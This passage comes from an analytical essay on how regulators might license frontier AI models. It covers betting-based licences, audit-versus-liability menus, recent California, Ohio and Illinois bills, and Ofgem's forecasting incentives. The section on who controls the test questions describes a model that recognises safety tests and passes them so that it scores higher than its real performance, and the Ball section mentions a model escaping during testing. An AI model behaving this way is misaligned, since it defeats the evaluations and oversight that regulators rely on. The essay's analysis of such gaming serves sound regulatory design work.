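Singh and colleagues call the outcome perfect if every non-compliant developer stays out and every compliant one can find a licence worth more to it than the fee. Their main theorem is that a licensor can achieve a perfect outcome only if its rules also forbid every random mixture of forbidden models, meaning a service that sends each request to one of several such models at random. Mathematically, the forbidden models' test results must form a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains its own boundary, so a model exactly at the limit counts as forbidden.

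A licence's average value for a half-and-half mixture of two forbidden models is midway between its average values for the two models. If the licence isn't worth the fee for either model, it isn't worth the fee for the mixture. So if the rules permit the mixture, the licensor has to either shut it out or offer a licence that would be profitable for at least one of the forbidden models. If the forbidden set is closed and convex, the licensor can always separate a permitted model from all the forbidden ones and base a licence on that separation.

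A requirement that one average score exceed a threshold meets this condition, but a checklist usually doesn't. Suppose the filters must stop more than 95 percent of requests for help with hacking and the same share of requests for help with biological weapons, and each test is equally likely to be of either kind. Model A stops 99 percent of the hacking requests and 93 percent of the biological ones. Model B stops 93 percent of the hacking requests and 99 percent of the biological ones. The rules forbid both models but permit a service that chooses between them at random, because it stops 96 percent of each kind. A single model that stops 96 percent of each would produce the same results, so any licence on which its developer could expect to profit would also be profitable in expectation for the developer of at least one of A and B.

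To fix this, *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proposes regulating the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the forbidden models. This keeps A and B out, but it also shuts out some compliant developers. In the example, a model is allowed only if its two failure rates add up to less than 5 percentage points, so a model that stops 97 percent of each kind of request is excluded even though it meets both requirements. With ten such requirements, all ten failure rates together would have to be below 5 points. That means an average pass rate above 99.5 percent, which would exclude even a model that scored 99 percent in every category.

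Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing the checklist with a weighted average. A licensor could count one biological failure as heavily as a hundred minor ones and set a single threshold for the total. This makes exact sorting possible again, but it lets a developer make up for weak biological filters with excellent hacking filters, which the checklist may have been meant to prevent.

The licensor has another option if it can test the same model many times and the developer can't swap models between tests, because the theorem's arithmetic treats the evidence as a single draw. The licensor could keep a separate running stake for each requirement, start both at C, and make the licence worth the lower of the two. The developer of a model that fails either requirement still can't expect to recover its fee, because the lower stake can't be worth more on average than the stake for the failed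 requirement. The developer of the model that stops 96 percent of both kinds of request could now profit, but it would typically take about 4,000 tests in each category for the licence to reach the $2 billion cap. That many tests is practical for automated attacks but hardly for tests that need human experts.

### Three experiments

None of the paper's experiments concerns a frontier model. One simulates the mixture problem with a model whose results fall into three categories. The regulator forbids any model whose results split 35, 35 and 30 percent, in any of the three possible orders. A provider picks among the three forbidden models at random, so each category gets a third of the results. A regulator that compares this split with each forbidden one separately finds no match and grants a licence. If the regulator also tests against all the mixtures, the provider can't profit and doesn't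 take part. The simulation illustrates the theorem, but it is little evidence of how companies would behave, since the simulated provider does whatever the theory prescribes.

The second experiment used Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which a model has to sort into landbirds and waterbirds. In 95 percent of the 4,795 training pictures, the background matches the bird, so a model can score well by looking at the background. Only 56 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The regulator wanted to exclude models that used this shortcut. It set a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, and compared a model trained in the ordinary way with one trained to do well on its worst group of pictures. After 300 pictures used for calibration, the second model's licence rose to the cap, while the ordinary model's licence never grew enough to recover the fee. Nearly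 all the difference came from the hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

The regulator here defined the forbidden set as the ordinary model itself, mixed in any proportion with random guessing, so it already had a copy of what it wanted to keep out. A licensor of frontier models wouldn't have a copy of the dangerous model to compare an application with.

The third experiment needed no such copy. Simulated providers had to keep the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions below 60 percentage points. The regulator repeatedly took one person from each group and checked whether their predictions differed. A provider with a gap of 60 points stayed out, as it should have, but so did a compliant one with a gap of 50 points. Providers took part only when the gap was about 45 points or less. The measure exaggerates the gap because two people's predictions can also differ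 by chance. With a true gap of 50 points, they differ 58 percent of the time, which is too close to the limit for the stake to grow quickly.

### Betting on rare disasters

The filter example works because a filter can fail hundreds of times during testing without hurting anyone. If the licensor required fewer than one failure in a million, a developer making the largest permitted bet would need about 4.6 million consecutive passes to multiply its stake a hundredfold. It could perhaps run that many automated attacks, but not that many studies with volunteers.

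Betting on whether a disaster happens is even less practical. In the cyber model example, a high-risk model has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster during its commercial life. To keep its developer from expecting a profit, the licence can grow by at most 11 percent (1/0.9) if no disaster happens. A low-risk developer would then have to stake about $3.7 billion to expect the $400 million profit it could otherwise make. That is nearly the $4 billion a high-risk developer needed to have at risk before ordinary liability would deter it.

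The bet therefore has to be on something testers can observe often, such as blocked attacks. Whatever the value of λ, someone must still judge how far a high blocking rate reduces the chance of a disaster. The formula also treats all failures alike unless the licensor scores them by severity. In the filter example, a developer whose model handed over a working weapon design would lose only 80 percent of its stake. The licensor could cancel the licence after such a failure without weakening the guarantee, because cancellation only lowers what a non-compliant developer can expect to earn.

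### Who controls the test questions?

The developer has to place each bet before it knows the result. Suppose it can see the questions in advance, and its model passes 90 out of 100 when the requirement is 95. It can set λ to zero for the ten questions the model will fail and bet the maximum on the other 90, which turns its $20 million into the full $2 billion even though the model doesn't comply.

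A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem. Its filters might stop 90 percent of real attacks but recognise four-fifths of the tests. If they pass all of those and 90 percent of the rest, they score 98 percent. With a λ of 0.84, the licence is then worth about $240 million on average after 100 tests.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 100 attacks are all rewordings of one attack, a model that blocks the first will probably block the rest, and the developer's stake will grow sixty-onefold based on what is really one result. The guarantee in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* assumes independent results drawn from the conditions the licensor cares about, and the paper lists gaming and overfitting to benchmarks among the obstacles to AI regulation. A licensor would have to write or buy new questions, keep them secret until the developer has bet, and run the tests itself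 or hire someone to do it.

### Capping users instead of revenue

No American, European or Chinese authority can currently use a model's test results to limit what its developer earns from it. Such a limit would also be hard to enforce, because a company could bundle the model with other products, book sales abroad, or profit from using the model in-house.

Limiting the number of users is closer to what officials already do, as in the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Suppose a model could reach 10 million users and earn $2 billion, or $200 per user. A $20 million fee would then buy the right to serve 100,000 users, and 99 passed tests and one failed test would raise the limit to about 1.2 million.

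But a developer would fill the first places with its best customers. Suppose 100,000 corporate users bring in $5,000 each, or $500 million in total. A developer with a non-compliant model could then pay the $20 million fee, set λ to zero, and keep those users without betting anything, for a profit of $480 million. To prevent this, the licensor has to price places at what the most profitable users bring in. At $5,000 each, the fee would buy only 4,000 places, and the stake would have to grow 2,500-fold to reach 10 million users. For the 99 percent model, this would take about 320 tests instead of 190, which adds little work if the tests are automated.

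The licensor would also have to decide what counts as a user, because one business account can serve thousands of people through another company's app. A limit on the computing power used to run the model might be easier to check. Either limit would reduce everyday harms roughly in proportion to use, but a single customer could still cause a disaster. The licensor would therefore have to decide separately whether anyone should have access to the most dangerous capabilities, however well the developer's bets turned out.

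## Can a choice of licences make developers reveal their risk?

A licensor can also learn about a model by offering its developer two licences with different conditions and seeing which one it picks. Economists call this screening and the set of licences a menu. Car insurers screen drivers in a similar way. A driver who expects few accidents takes the cheaper policy and agrees to pay the first $2,000 of any damage, while a driver who expects many accidents pays more for full cover.

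### The audit track and the liability track

Suppose a licensor can't tell developers with safe models from developers with risky ones, so it offers two licences, one meant for each type. This works if each type does better with the licence meant for it than with the other, and both would rather apply than stay away. A flat fee can't separate them because both types pay the same amount. At least one licence needs a condition that costs a risky developer more than a safe one, such as a fine for hazards that an auditor finds.

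In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (March 2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argues that governments regulate AI badly because they can't see a company's true costs, motives or daily conduct. He says companies he works with abandoned hiring algorithms that chose more fairly than people did, because the legal risk was too great. According to a summary on the website aritang, he proposes letting companies choose between two tracks. A company that gives a certified auditor full access gets lighter rules. One that keeps its files closed faces strict liability, which means it pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was.

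Some invented figures show how this could work. The audit track costs a developer $20 million, plus a $300 million fine if the auditor finds a hazard. The chance of that is 2 percent for a safe model and 60 percent for a risky one. The liability track costs nothing at first, but the developer pays $1 billion if the model causes harm. The chance of harm is 5 percent for a safe model and 15 percent for a risky one. The table shows what each developer expects to pay, in millions of dollars, under these figures and under two less favourable assumptions.

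| Situation | Safe developer: audit / liability | Risky developer: audit / liability | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 26 / 50 | 200 / 150 | Safe takes audit, risky takes liability |
| Developers can pay only $400 million | 26 / 20 | 200 / 60 | Both take liability |
| Auditor finds only 20 percent of risky models' hazards | 26 / 50 | 80 / 150 | Both take audit |

With the original figures, each developer picks the track meant for it, so the licensor learns which model is risky without having to trust what the developers say. Any fine between about $217 million and $1.5 billion would have the same effect if everything else stayed the same, so the licensor has some room for error in setting it.

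The licensor has to leave the safe developer an advantage, which economists call an information rent. A safe developer can always take the liability track, where it expects to pay $50 million and a risky one expects to pay $150 million. It will choose the audit track only if that costs it no more than $50 million, so it always ends up at least $100 million better off than the risky developer. This limits how thorough the audit can be. If a proper audit cost $60 million, the safe developer would expect to pay $66 million including the possible fine, so it would choose liability unless the licensor covered at least $16 million.

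### When the company can't pay or the auditor misses the hazard

If each developer can pay no more than $400 million, the safe developer expects to pay $20 million on the liability track and the risky one $60 million. Both therefore choose that track, and the licensor can't tell which developer is riskier. Unreliable courts could have the same effect even if developers can pay in full. If victims won only half the time, the liability track would cost the safe developer an expected $25 million and the risky one $75 million. Both would again choose it, though the safe developer would save only $1 million compared with the $26 million it expects to pay for the audit.

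The licensor could restore the separation by paying half of the $20 million audit cost. The safe developer would then expect to pay $16 million on the audit track, so it would return to that track. The risky developer would stay on the liability track, but it would expect to pay only $60 million for a model that causes $150 million of harm on average. The licensor would know which model was risky, but victims would still bear most of the damage.

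When the possible disaster is larger, the menu can lead each type of developer to choose the track meant for the other. In the cyber model example, the developer can pay at most $3 billion of the $20 billion damage. On the liability track, a low-risk developer with a 0.25 percent chance of a disaster would expect to pay $7.5 million, and a high-risk developer with a 10 percent chance would expect to pay $300 million. If the audit track still costs them $26 million and $200 million respectively, the low-risk developer chooses liability and the high-risk developer chooses the audit, so a licensor that took the choice of an audit as a sign of safety would misjudge every applicant.

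The menu also fails if the audit is weak. If the auditor finds the risky model's hazards only 20 percent of the time, its developer expects to pay $80 million on the audit track and chooses that track, as the safe developer does. To make the risky developer choose the liability track again, the auditor would have to find at least 43 percent of hazards, or the fine would have to rise to $650 million. The larger fine would cost the safe developer only $7 million more on average, but it works only if the risky developer can pay it. A later section considers how much auditing the licensor can rely on.

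The two tracks also differ in how they affect a developer's conduct after approval. Suppose a developer could save $15 million by switching off a filter, raising the chance of harm from 5 to 15 percent. On the liability track, this would add $100 million to its expected damages, so it would leave the filter on. On the audit track, nothing would stop it from switching the filter off once the auditor had left. To deter this, the licensor could keep developers on the audit track liable for a fifth of the damage. Switching off the filter would then add $20 million to the developer's expected damages, more than the $15 million saved. Both developers would still choose the tracks meant for them, since the audit track would cost the safe one $36 million and the risky one $230 million.

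### A second licence for dangerous models

Even when the menu of licences makes developers reveal their risk, the risky developer still releases its model. This may be acceptable if the harm is $1 billion and the developer can pay for it. Release makes no sense for the high-risk cyber model, because it would cost the public a net $1.5 billion. For losses of that size, the second option on the menu has to be restricted use or refusal.

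Suppose the cyber model's developer can apply for a full licence worth $400 million or take a restricted licence worth $60 million, which lets it serve only vetted security teams. The full licence requires the same $20 million audit. If the auditor finds a hazard, the developer loses the licence and pays a penalty. A high-risk developer has a 40 percent chance of passing the audit, so without the penalty it would expect to gain $140 million from applying for the full licence. With a penalty of $150 million, it would expect to gain only $50 million, so it would take the restricted licence. A low-risk developer would still expect to gain $369 million from the full licence.

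Offering a restricted licence reduces the penalty needed to keep the high-risk developer from applying for a full licence. The penalty has to exceed $133 million, compared with $233 million if the only alternative were refusal. However, the licensor has to let the high-risk developer earn $60 million in profit that refusal would have denied it. If the auditor found only 20 percent of the hazards, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion even with the restricted licence on offer.

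Developers of high-risk models will choose the restricted licence, so its conditions have to make even a high-risk model safe enough. The licensor shouldn't offer that licence if a few vetted customers could still cause a disaster or a thief could copy the model. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Amodei argued for blocking or reversing the release of frontier models that do not meet high safety standards. No developer would choose refusal from a menu. To keep developers that expect to fail from applying, the licensor again needs strict tests and deposits that make a bluff unprofitable.

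### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a bargain that looks similar to Fryer's. A government commission would license several private certifiers. Developers could choose to join a certifier, which would set safety standards and audit its members every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm that a user caused by misusing its model. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as fraud by a model that escaped during testing.

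The two proposals rest on opposite views of the courts. Fryer's liability track works only if courts charge developers roughly the true cost of the harm. Ball doubts that they can, because most cases end in dismissal or settlement, juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half the money goes to victims. He also thinks suing a developer over a user's crime is like suing a telephone company over a fraud committed by phone. The comparison is weaker when a developer knows its model is unusually good at hacking, since a phone company usually can't do much to make its service less useful to criminals.

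Ball's bargain would not by itself separate safe developers from risky ones well, because protection from lawsuits is worth most to developers who expect to be sued. With the figures used above, that protection would save a safe developer $50 million and a risky one $150 million. Suppose certification costs $20 million, and the certifier rejects 2 percent of safe models and 60 percent of risky ones. The safe developer would gain $29 million on average from applying, and the risky one would gain $40 million. Since a developer that fails pays no fine, the certifier would have to reject about 87 percent of risky models before applying became unprofitable for their developers. Ball, however, wants certification to make every member more careful, and a certifier does more good by getting a developer to fix its model than by only identifying the model as risky.

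He suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, for example those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the developer might get only a presumption that it took reasonable care, or no protection at all. This would preserve the threat of lawsuits for the largest disasters, although that threat is already weakest for them.

Competing certifiers might attract clients by being lenient. To deter this, Ball would let the commission close any certifier it finds negligent, and all of that certifier's clients would lose their protection. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier that also serves careless ones. But suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million and has a 10 percent chance of losing its licence. If the developer's protection is worth $50 million, its expected loss is $5 million, less than the saving,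 so it would still choose the lenient certifier. The commission might also hesitate to close a certifier that served most of the industry. The idea of competing private regulators comes largely from *Regulatory Markets* by Hadfield and Clark (2026), who hope it would provide technical skill that governments lack without leaving decisions about values to industry.

### What lawmakers did with the bargain

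California considered a version of this bargain but passed a much weaker one. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, sponsored the bill, SB 813. Under the May 2025 version, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In August 2026 lawmakers dropped a planned state commission and its safety standards, a change the software industry group BSA welcomed. The final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, leaves audits voluntary. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

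A weak reward could attract risky developers rather than safe ones. Suppose an audit reduces a developer's expected damages by 30 percent, saving a safe developer $15 million and a risky one $45 million. If the audit costs $20 million, only the risky developer has a financial reason to buy it. The law refers to whether an audit took place, whatever it found. A bad report might still help victims in court, which would make an audit less attractive to a risky developer. Nobody yet knows how courts will read the clause.

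The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* offers much stronger protection and ties it more closely to honest reporting. Courts would presume that a developer was not liable for a risk if a licensed organisation had verified its model for that risk. To overcome this presumption, victims would need clear and convincing evidence that serious misconduct caused their injury. Misconduct includes misleading the verifier, failing to tell it about newly discovered risks and ignoring its corrections. A developer that conceals a bad result could therefore lose its protection when victims sue, but only if they discover the concealment and can prove it to this standard.

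The Ohio bill is also very hard on verifiers. It would require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified caused a material harm of the kind it was meant to prevent, although the attorney general could first give the verifier a chance to correct the problem. Suppose a verifier has 20 clients, each with a safe model that has an independent 5 percent chance of causing such harm. Even if the verifier made no mistakes, the chance that at least one model causes such harm is 64 percent. Verifiers might respond by accepting very few clients, or by certifying only against unlikely harms.

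According to its synopsis, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would exempt a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A risky developer could write these documents about as easily as a safe one, so both would publish them and the licensor would learn nothing from the choice. OpenAI backed SB3444, while Anthropic supported a rival bill that required a public safety plan and incident reports. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB3444 was unlikely to pass, and in May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills.

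### When the licensor can't charge or fine anyone

All these menus depend on money. If the licensor can only approve or refuse, and has only the developers' reports to rely on, every developer will report a low risk and the licensor will have to treat them all alike. Long waits and expensive tests can partly replace fines, but only if they burden developers of risky models more than developers of safer ones.

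When a company applies repeatedly, the licensor can also limit how many of its models get a quick decision. It could tell a company planning ten models that eight will get a quick decision and two must wait for a full review, and let the company choose which two. This limits exaggeration because the company can't claim that every model is urgent. But the company will choose the two models for which delay costs it least, and these need not be the most dangerous. The quota is therefore a better check on claims about the cost of delay than on claims about risk. The next section covers menus that use the same principle to draw out honest cost forecasts.

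One could also consult someone who always wants refusal. In *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents*, Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues study a decision between two options when one party always wants the first and the other always wants the second. Each party has private information, and nobody can pay anyone. Consulting the parties doesn't help if both know exactly the same thing. One party's gain is always the other's loss, so any rule under which both tell the truth must approve low-risk and high-risk models equally often.

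The licensor can sometimes do better if the developer and a security group know different things. Suppose the developer knows whether its model is powerful, and the security group, which always wants refusal, knows whether defenders are prepared. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. The licensor approves a powerful model if defenders are prepared, and a weak model if they aren't. Whatever either party reports, it faces a 50 percent chance of approval, so neither gains by lying. This rule prevents the release of a powerful model when defenders are unprepared, but it also refuses a weak model when they are prepared, which is the safest combination. Officials would struggle to defend that refusal, and the rule would fail if either party could guess what the other knew.

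### Developers that don't know their own type

A developer can reveal only what it knows, and according to the summary of Fryer's proposal on aritang, a start-up may still be learning how its own system behaves. With the original figures, a developer unsure whether its model is risky will choose the audit track if it thinks the chance is below about 32 percent. If one model in five is risky and no developer knows more than that, they will all choose the audit, at an expected cost of $61 million instead of $70 million. The licensor then learns nothing from their choice, but the audits still find hazards in 60 percent of the risky models.

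Overconfident developers may also end up on the audit track, which is the better place for them. If a risky developer wrongly believes that its model is safe, it expects the audit to cost $26 million and chooses it. An outsider then examines the model, and the developer may learn of its mistake. On the liability track, nobody would check its forecast until harm occurred. Some companies, however, underestimate the chance of a disaster but correctly expect an auditor to find faults. Such a company might expect to pay $50 million under liability and $200 million under the audit, so it would choose liability and keep its files private. A licensor should therefore be careful about treating the choice of liability as an admission that the developer knows its model is dangerous.

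### Would the licensor keep its side of the bargain?

A developer that chooses the liability track in effect tells the licensor that its model is probably risky, so the licensor will be tempted to add restrictions. Suppose these would cost the developer $100 million. If the developer expected them, the liability track would cost it $250 million in all, more than the $200 million it expects to pay on the audit track. It would then choose the audit track, and its choice would no longer reveal its risk.

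Safe developers have a similar worry. Choosing the audit shows that a developer can pass one cheaply, so the licensor may demand more next time. Suppose a safe developer expects to pay $26 million for the audit track this year, and expects the licensor to close the liability track to it next year and require an $80 million audit. It would pay $106 million over the two years, compared with $100 million if it chose liability both years, as risky developers do. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It matters for frontier AI because the same few companies repeatedly seek approval for new models. Opening its files could also expose a safe developer to lawsuits. If that added $25 million to its expected costs, the audit track would cost $51 million, and the developer would choose liability.

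Events in California show how quickly the terms can change. Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the law's deadlines forward. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, Newsom also asked experts to consider placing verifiers inside AI companies and creating a government-verified "kill switch". No developer had yet chosen an audit under the new law. Both proposals may be good ideas, but a company deciding whether to volunteer for an audit now has to consider what volunteers might face later.

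A licensor could fix the terms in the licence for a set period and promise not to use the developer's choice of option as a reason to change them. It would still need to act on new evidence, such as an accident, a theft or a major change to the model. The licence could list these events, and a court could decide whether one had happened. American officials can't make this promise credibly until they publish their criteria for restricting models.

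Keeping such a promise would be wrong if it meant leaving a model on sale after the licensor had learned that it could cause a $20 billion disaster. Developers would also be unlikely to believe the promise. The licensor should therefore assume that every model under the second licence is high-risk, and set restrictions that it would still find sufficient once it knew this for certain.

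## How can a licensor get honest projections of cost and risk?

To set restrictions on a model, a licensor has to weigh the cost of each safeguard against the harm it prevents. Both estimates come largely from the developer. The developer pays for the safeguard while the public bears most of the harm, so the developer gains if the licensor overestimates the cost or underestimates the risk.

Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the $20 billion cyber disaster. The developer privately expects the safeguard to cost $60 million and puts the chance of a disaster without it at 1 percent. Halving that chance prevents $100 million of expected harm, so the licensor should require the safeguard. If the developer reports a cost of $120 million, or a risk of 0.5 percent, the licensor drops the requirement and the public loses $40 million in expected net benefit. Two smaller distortions can together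 have the same effect. If the developer reports a cost of $75 million and a risk of 0.7 percent, the safeguard seems to prevent only $70 million of harm, less than its reported cost, although neither false figure alone would have changed the decision.

A larger understatement gets a dangerous model approved. Release is worth $500 million, so the licensor should refuse any model with more than a 2.5 percent chance of causing the disaster. The high-risk model has a 10 percent chance, so its developer can get it approved by reporting less than a quarter of the true risk. Exaggerating the safeguard's cost can backfire, however, because if the licensor won't approve the model without the safeguard, a very high reported cost makes the whole release look pointless.

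### Why a menu beats a single allowance

In the 1980s, economists worked out how to regulate a firm that knows its costs better than the regulator does. Suppose a licensor charges a licence fee and lets developers deduct the cost of required safeguards. Half the developers would spend $80 million on these safeguards and the other half $120 million. Careful management would cut either bill by $20 million but take up $10 million worth of managers' time.

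If the licensor allows every developer the same fixed deduction, it has to be $110 million, or the high-cost developers would lose money by complying. The low-cost developers need only $70 million and keep the other $40 million. If the licensor instead lets developers deduct whatever they spend, they don't try to save, and the average deduction is $100 million. The licensor can lower the average to $96 million by letting developers choose between a fixed $72 million and their actual costs. The low-cost developers then take the fixed sum, manage carefully and keep $2 million, while the high-cost developers deduct $120 million.

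Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole derived a more finely graded menu in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). The firms with the lowest costs keep everything they save. Firms with higher costs get larger allowances but keep a smaller share of any savings, which makes the larger allowances unattractive to a firm that could save a lot.

This works only if the regulator sees the final cost. A licensor can't see the cost of losing customers to a filter, because nobody observes the sales the developer would have made without it. David Baron and Roger Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982) deals with costs the regulator never sees. Under its scheme, a firm that claims high costs may charge more but sells less, so a firm with low costs would lose too much business by making the same claim.

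A licensor could apply the same idea to a filter. Suppose a model would earn $40 from each of 10 million users, and the filter costs one developer $5 per user and another $20. The licensor lets developers skip the filter if they accept a limit of 6 million users, which would earn them $240 million. The first developer would earn $350 million with the filter, so it keeps the filter, while the second would earn only $200 million with it, so it accepts the limit. Like any limit on users, this is suitable only for filters against everyday harms.

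### The British energy regulator's menu

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, limits what regional electricity and gas network monopolies may collect from customers. It bases the limits partly on the companies' own spending forecasts, so a company can gain by overstating its forecast and then spending less. In the mid-2000s Ofgem introduced the Information Quality Incentive (IQI) to remove that gain.

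Under the scheme, Ofgem estimated what a company needed to spend and scaled that estimate to 100. The company's allowance was three-quarters of Ofgem's estimate plus one-quarter of the company's forecast. A company that forecast less kept a larger share of any savings, bore a larger share of any overspending, and got a better upfront payment. The table shows part of the version for electricity distributors, taken from *British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 ruling by the Competition and Markets Authority. Amounts are in millions of pounds for every £100 million that Ofgem thought necessary.

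| | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 97.5 | 100 | 102.5 | 105 | 107.5 |
| Company's share of savings or overspending | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Upfront payment | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −3.9 |
| Company's result if it spends 90 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Company's result if it spends 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
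| Company's result if it spends 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Company's result if it spends 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 | −9.6 |

Whatever a company spends, it earns the most if it forecasted that amount. A company that will spend 100 gains 1.7 if it forecasts 100. If it forecasts 130, its allowance rises to 107.5 and it keeps 45 percent of the extra 7.5, or about 3.4, but the upfront penalty of 3.9 exceeds that gain. Without the upfront payments, 130 would be the most profitable forecast in the table.

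### Why Ofgem gave it up

The companies still forecast too much. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) showed forecasts between 1 and 23 percent above expected spending, depending on the sector and the group of companies. Part of the difference may have been real savings, and some came from Ofgem's own decisions. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018) points out that Ofgem based the gas networks' allowances for replacing iron mains on an older, more expensive approach. The scheme may still have helped, since nobody knows what the companies would have forecast without it.

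One weakness, visible in the table, is that the penalty for an inflated forecast is small. A company that will spend 100 and forecasts 110 loses only 0.2, or £200,000 for every £100 million. Even under a stricter version that Ofgem tested, a forecast 15 percent too high would have cost a company only about 1 percent of its spending. An executive who worries about overspending may think a little padding is worth the loss.

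The companies' forecasts also influenced Ofgem's own estimate, which was more damaging. Suppose a company that will spend 100 forecasts 110. If this leads Ofgem to raise its estimate by only a tenth of the exaggeration, from 100 to 101, the scheme's formula gives the company about 2.1, more than the 1.7 it would have earned by telling the truth. If Ofgem raises its estimate to 105, the company gains about 4.6.

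Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) gave this as a main reason for dropping the IQI. Ofgem also found the scheme complicated and had seen no evidence that companies rewarded their own staff for accurate forecasts. Utility Week (2019) reported that Citizens Advice, the consumer body, supported the decision. SP Energy Networks, a regulated company, admitted the IQI had flaws but preferred to improve it.

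Ofgem had also changed the terms after the companies submitted their plans. In 2014 it cut its own estimates of efficient spending, which would have left no company in this group with an upfront reward, so it made all the upfront payments more generous. British Gas, whose bills include the networks' charges, appealed. The change would have cost customers about £290 million, and it could not improve the forecasts, because the companies had already submitted them and it didn't affect which forecast paid best. The CMA accepted that some adjustment was reasonable, because companies may lose trust in a regulator that changes its estimates after they submit their plans, which would affect the next round. But it partly upheld the appeal, cutting the companies' revenue by about £105 million, according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*.

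Under the replacement, the share of savings a company keeps depends on how well Ofgem can check its costs. Ofgem decided in May 2019 that companies would keep about 50 percent of savings on costs it could estimate confidently from independent evidence, such as past spending or competitive bids, and about 15 percent on the rest. Each company gets a single rate, averaged over all its costs. Companies also pay a penalty of 10 percent of any poorly justified costs that Ofgem removes from the less certain part of their plans. The networks objected that the savings rates give them the least reason to save where costs are most uncertain and potential savings may be largest. Ofgem later extended the system to electricity distribution, and in its December 2025 decisions kept rates of 39 percent for gas transmission and 50 percent for gas distribution, according to Oxera (2025).

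An AI licensor would find it harder to estimate costs independently than Ofgem did. Ofgem could compare 14 electricity distributors doing much the same work with well-known equipment, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, and their safeguards differ. The licensor could price the computing power a filter uses, but would have to rely on the developer for the number of staff needed to review suspicious accounts. Ofgem's later approach is better suited to this mix of costs that the licensor can and can't check. If $40 million of a $100 million safeguard is computing power and the rest is hard to check, blending rates of 50 percent for the computing power and 15 percent for the rest would let the developer keep 29 percent of any savings (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 15).

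### Weitzman's bonus

Soviet planners had a similar problem with factory managers, who understated what they could produce to get easy targets. In 1971 the planners introduced a bonus that depended on both the target the manager chose and the result. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the American economist Martin Weitzman explained why this could make managers honest and suggested using the same method for the costs of government contracts.

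An AI developer could forecast *f* safety incidents for the coming year, and the result would be the actual number, *x*. The licensor would award the developer 3(10 − *f*) points, then add 2 points for each incident below the forecast or subtract 5 for each incident above it.

| | Forecast 2 | Forecast 4 | Forecast 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 incidents happen | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| 4 incidents happen | 14 | 18 | 16 |
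| 6 incidents happen | 4 | 8 | 12 |

If the developer knows there will be 4 incidents, it earns 18 points by forecasting 4. For each extra incident it forecasts, it loses 3 points now and gets back only 2 later, so forecasting 6 earns 16. For each incident it leaves out, it gains 3 points now and loses 5 later, so forecasting 2 earns 14. Other rates would work as long as the points lost per forecast incident fall between the points returned for each one that doesn't happen and the points lost for each one beyond the forecast. Whatever it forecast, the developer also earns more when fewer incidents happen, so it still has a reason to prevent them.

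Weitzman recommended setting the rates in proportion to the real costs and benefits. An incident does less damage if the licensor expected it, because officials and customers can prepare. If preparation has already cost money, avoiding an expected incident saves less than if the licensor had known from the start that it wouldn't happen.

A developer usually doesn't know in advance how many incidents there will be. With these rates, it does best to choose a forecast with a two-thirds chance of being high enough, according to Weitzman's formula, (5 − 3)/(5 − 2). Reducing the 2 to 1 would lower that chance to half, and raising the 5 to 12 instead would increase it to 90 percent. A developer that dislikes risk will forecast more incidents than the formula suggests.

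This can hide the worst case. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of causing 4 incidents and a 5 percent chance of being copied by a thief and causing 500. The average is nearly 29, but the best forecast is still 4. To get a forecast that is high enough 99 percent of the time, the licensor would have to subtract 102 points for each incident above the forecast. If a point is worth $1 million, a developer that forecast 4 would owe more than $50 billion after 500 incidents, but a company with only $3 billion to lose would still forecast 4.

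The bonus also suffers from the ratchet effect. Suppose the licensor counts incidents in a trial year and uses that number in place of the 10 for the next five years. An extra incident that the developer has forecast loses it 3 points in the trial year but gains it 3 points in each of the next five. Weitzman expected the Soviet scheme to reduce this problem, because planners were supposed to fix the terms for five years, but he left the problem out of his calculations. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977), a comment on Weitzman's paper, began to analyse it. Grigoriadis says in lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice for this reason, but slides are weak evidence for a judgement about a whole economy.

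### Paying for accurate probabilities

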